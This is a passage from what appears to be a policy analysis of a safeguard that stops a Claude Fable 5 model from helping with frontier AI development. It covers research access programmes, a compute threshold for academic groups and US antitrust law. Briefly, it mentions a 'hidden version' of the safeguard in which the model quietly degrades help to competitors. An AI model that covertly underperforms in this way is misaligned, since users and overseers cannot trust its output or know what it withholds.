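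The Life Sciences Verification Program gives approved scientists access to a Mythos model with safeguards suited to professional research. All other safeguards stay on, so a verified biologist trying to train a very large model on DNA could presumably still trigger the safeguard on frontier LLM development.

AI researchers don't appear to have a programme of their own. Anthropic named only the other two programmes when it released Fable 5.1, and again in November in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). Its August announcement of the looser biology safeguards included a commitment to trusted access for professional biologists. It has made no similar publicly known commitment to AI researchers.

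A similar programme for academic AI researchers would be harder to run than the cybersecurity programme because academics usually publish their results. A security engineer who repairs a hospital's software gives attackers nothing useful, but when an academic publishes a better way to filter training data, every laboratory can use it, including careless ones. Anthropic restricts how members of the cybersecurity programme use their access to serve customers, but a similar ban on sharing results would make little sense for academic research.

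A limit on the size of the project might work better. Suppose that a university group trains a model for 30 days on 64 chips, each sustaining 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second. The total is

64 × (4 × 10¹⁴) × (2.6 × 10⁶ seconds) ≈ 6.6 × 10²² operations

The hypothetical frontier model described earlier needed nearly 700 times as much. Anthropic could approve groups that stay far below the frontier without judging each experiment's value or safety. Some of these groups' discoveries would still help larger laboratories, but the groups could make many of them with Opus 5 anyway.

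Larger developers would need a real safety review. An outside body would be a more credible reviewer than Anthropic, which would have an obvious conflict of interest in deciding which future competitors deserved its help.

### Competition law

US law generally lets a company acting alone refuse to help a rival, as the Supreme Court confirmed in *Verizon v. Trinko* (2004). The main exception comes from *Aspen Skiing* (1985), in which a dominant ski company ended a profitable joint ticket with a smaller competitor. Anthropic never offered Fable 5 to the public without the restriction. Its earlier models did help with frontier development, which a critic could compare to the joint ticket, but Anthropic still sells some of those models.

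Anyone suing over the safeguard as an abuse of monopoly power would also have to show that Anthropic had that power or was dangerously close to getting it. That would be difficult while OpenAI and Google sell strong models, though the availability of those models also weakens Anthropic's safety argument.

*AI Neutrality* (2026), a competition-policy paper hosted by Vanderbilt University, describes the companies that provide large general-purpose models as gatekeepers. A dominant provider can cut off a customer that becomes a competitor, or reduce its service in a way that is harder to detect, and either could put a start-up out of business. One of the paper's examples is Anthropic's decision to block the AI company xAI from using Anthropic's models through Cursor, a coding tool. The paper appeared five months before Fable 5, and the hidden version of the safeguard looks a lot like the less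 detectable method it describes. The visible version is milder, since customers know about it and can still use the model for other work.

The terms of service may raise a bigger competition question than the classifier. A start-up that obeyed the terms of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google would have to build a competing model without help from any of them. Similar terms do not prove an agreement between the companies, and a court would still ask how much market power each one has. But the argument that a start-up can go elsewhere is weaker when the main alternatives have the same rule.

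If the leading AI companies agreed to withhold the same help from other developers as Anthropic does, their agreement would be much easier to challenge in court than Anthropic's own policy is. In September, four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google under the Sherman Act, the main US antitrust law, for allegedly agreeing to slow AI down. According to *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026), they built the complaint from the companies' public statements, including a remark by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that coordinating the pace of development would require an antitrust waiver. The suit concerns the alleged pact, not the safeguard on Fable 5.

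No competition regulator appears to have responded publicly to the safeguard.
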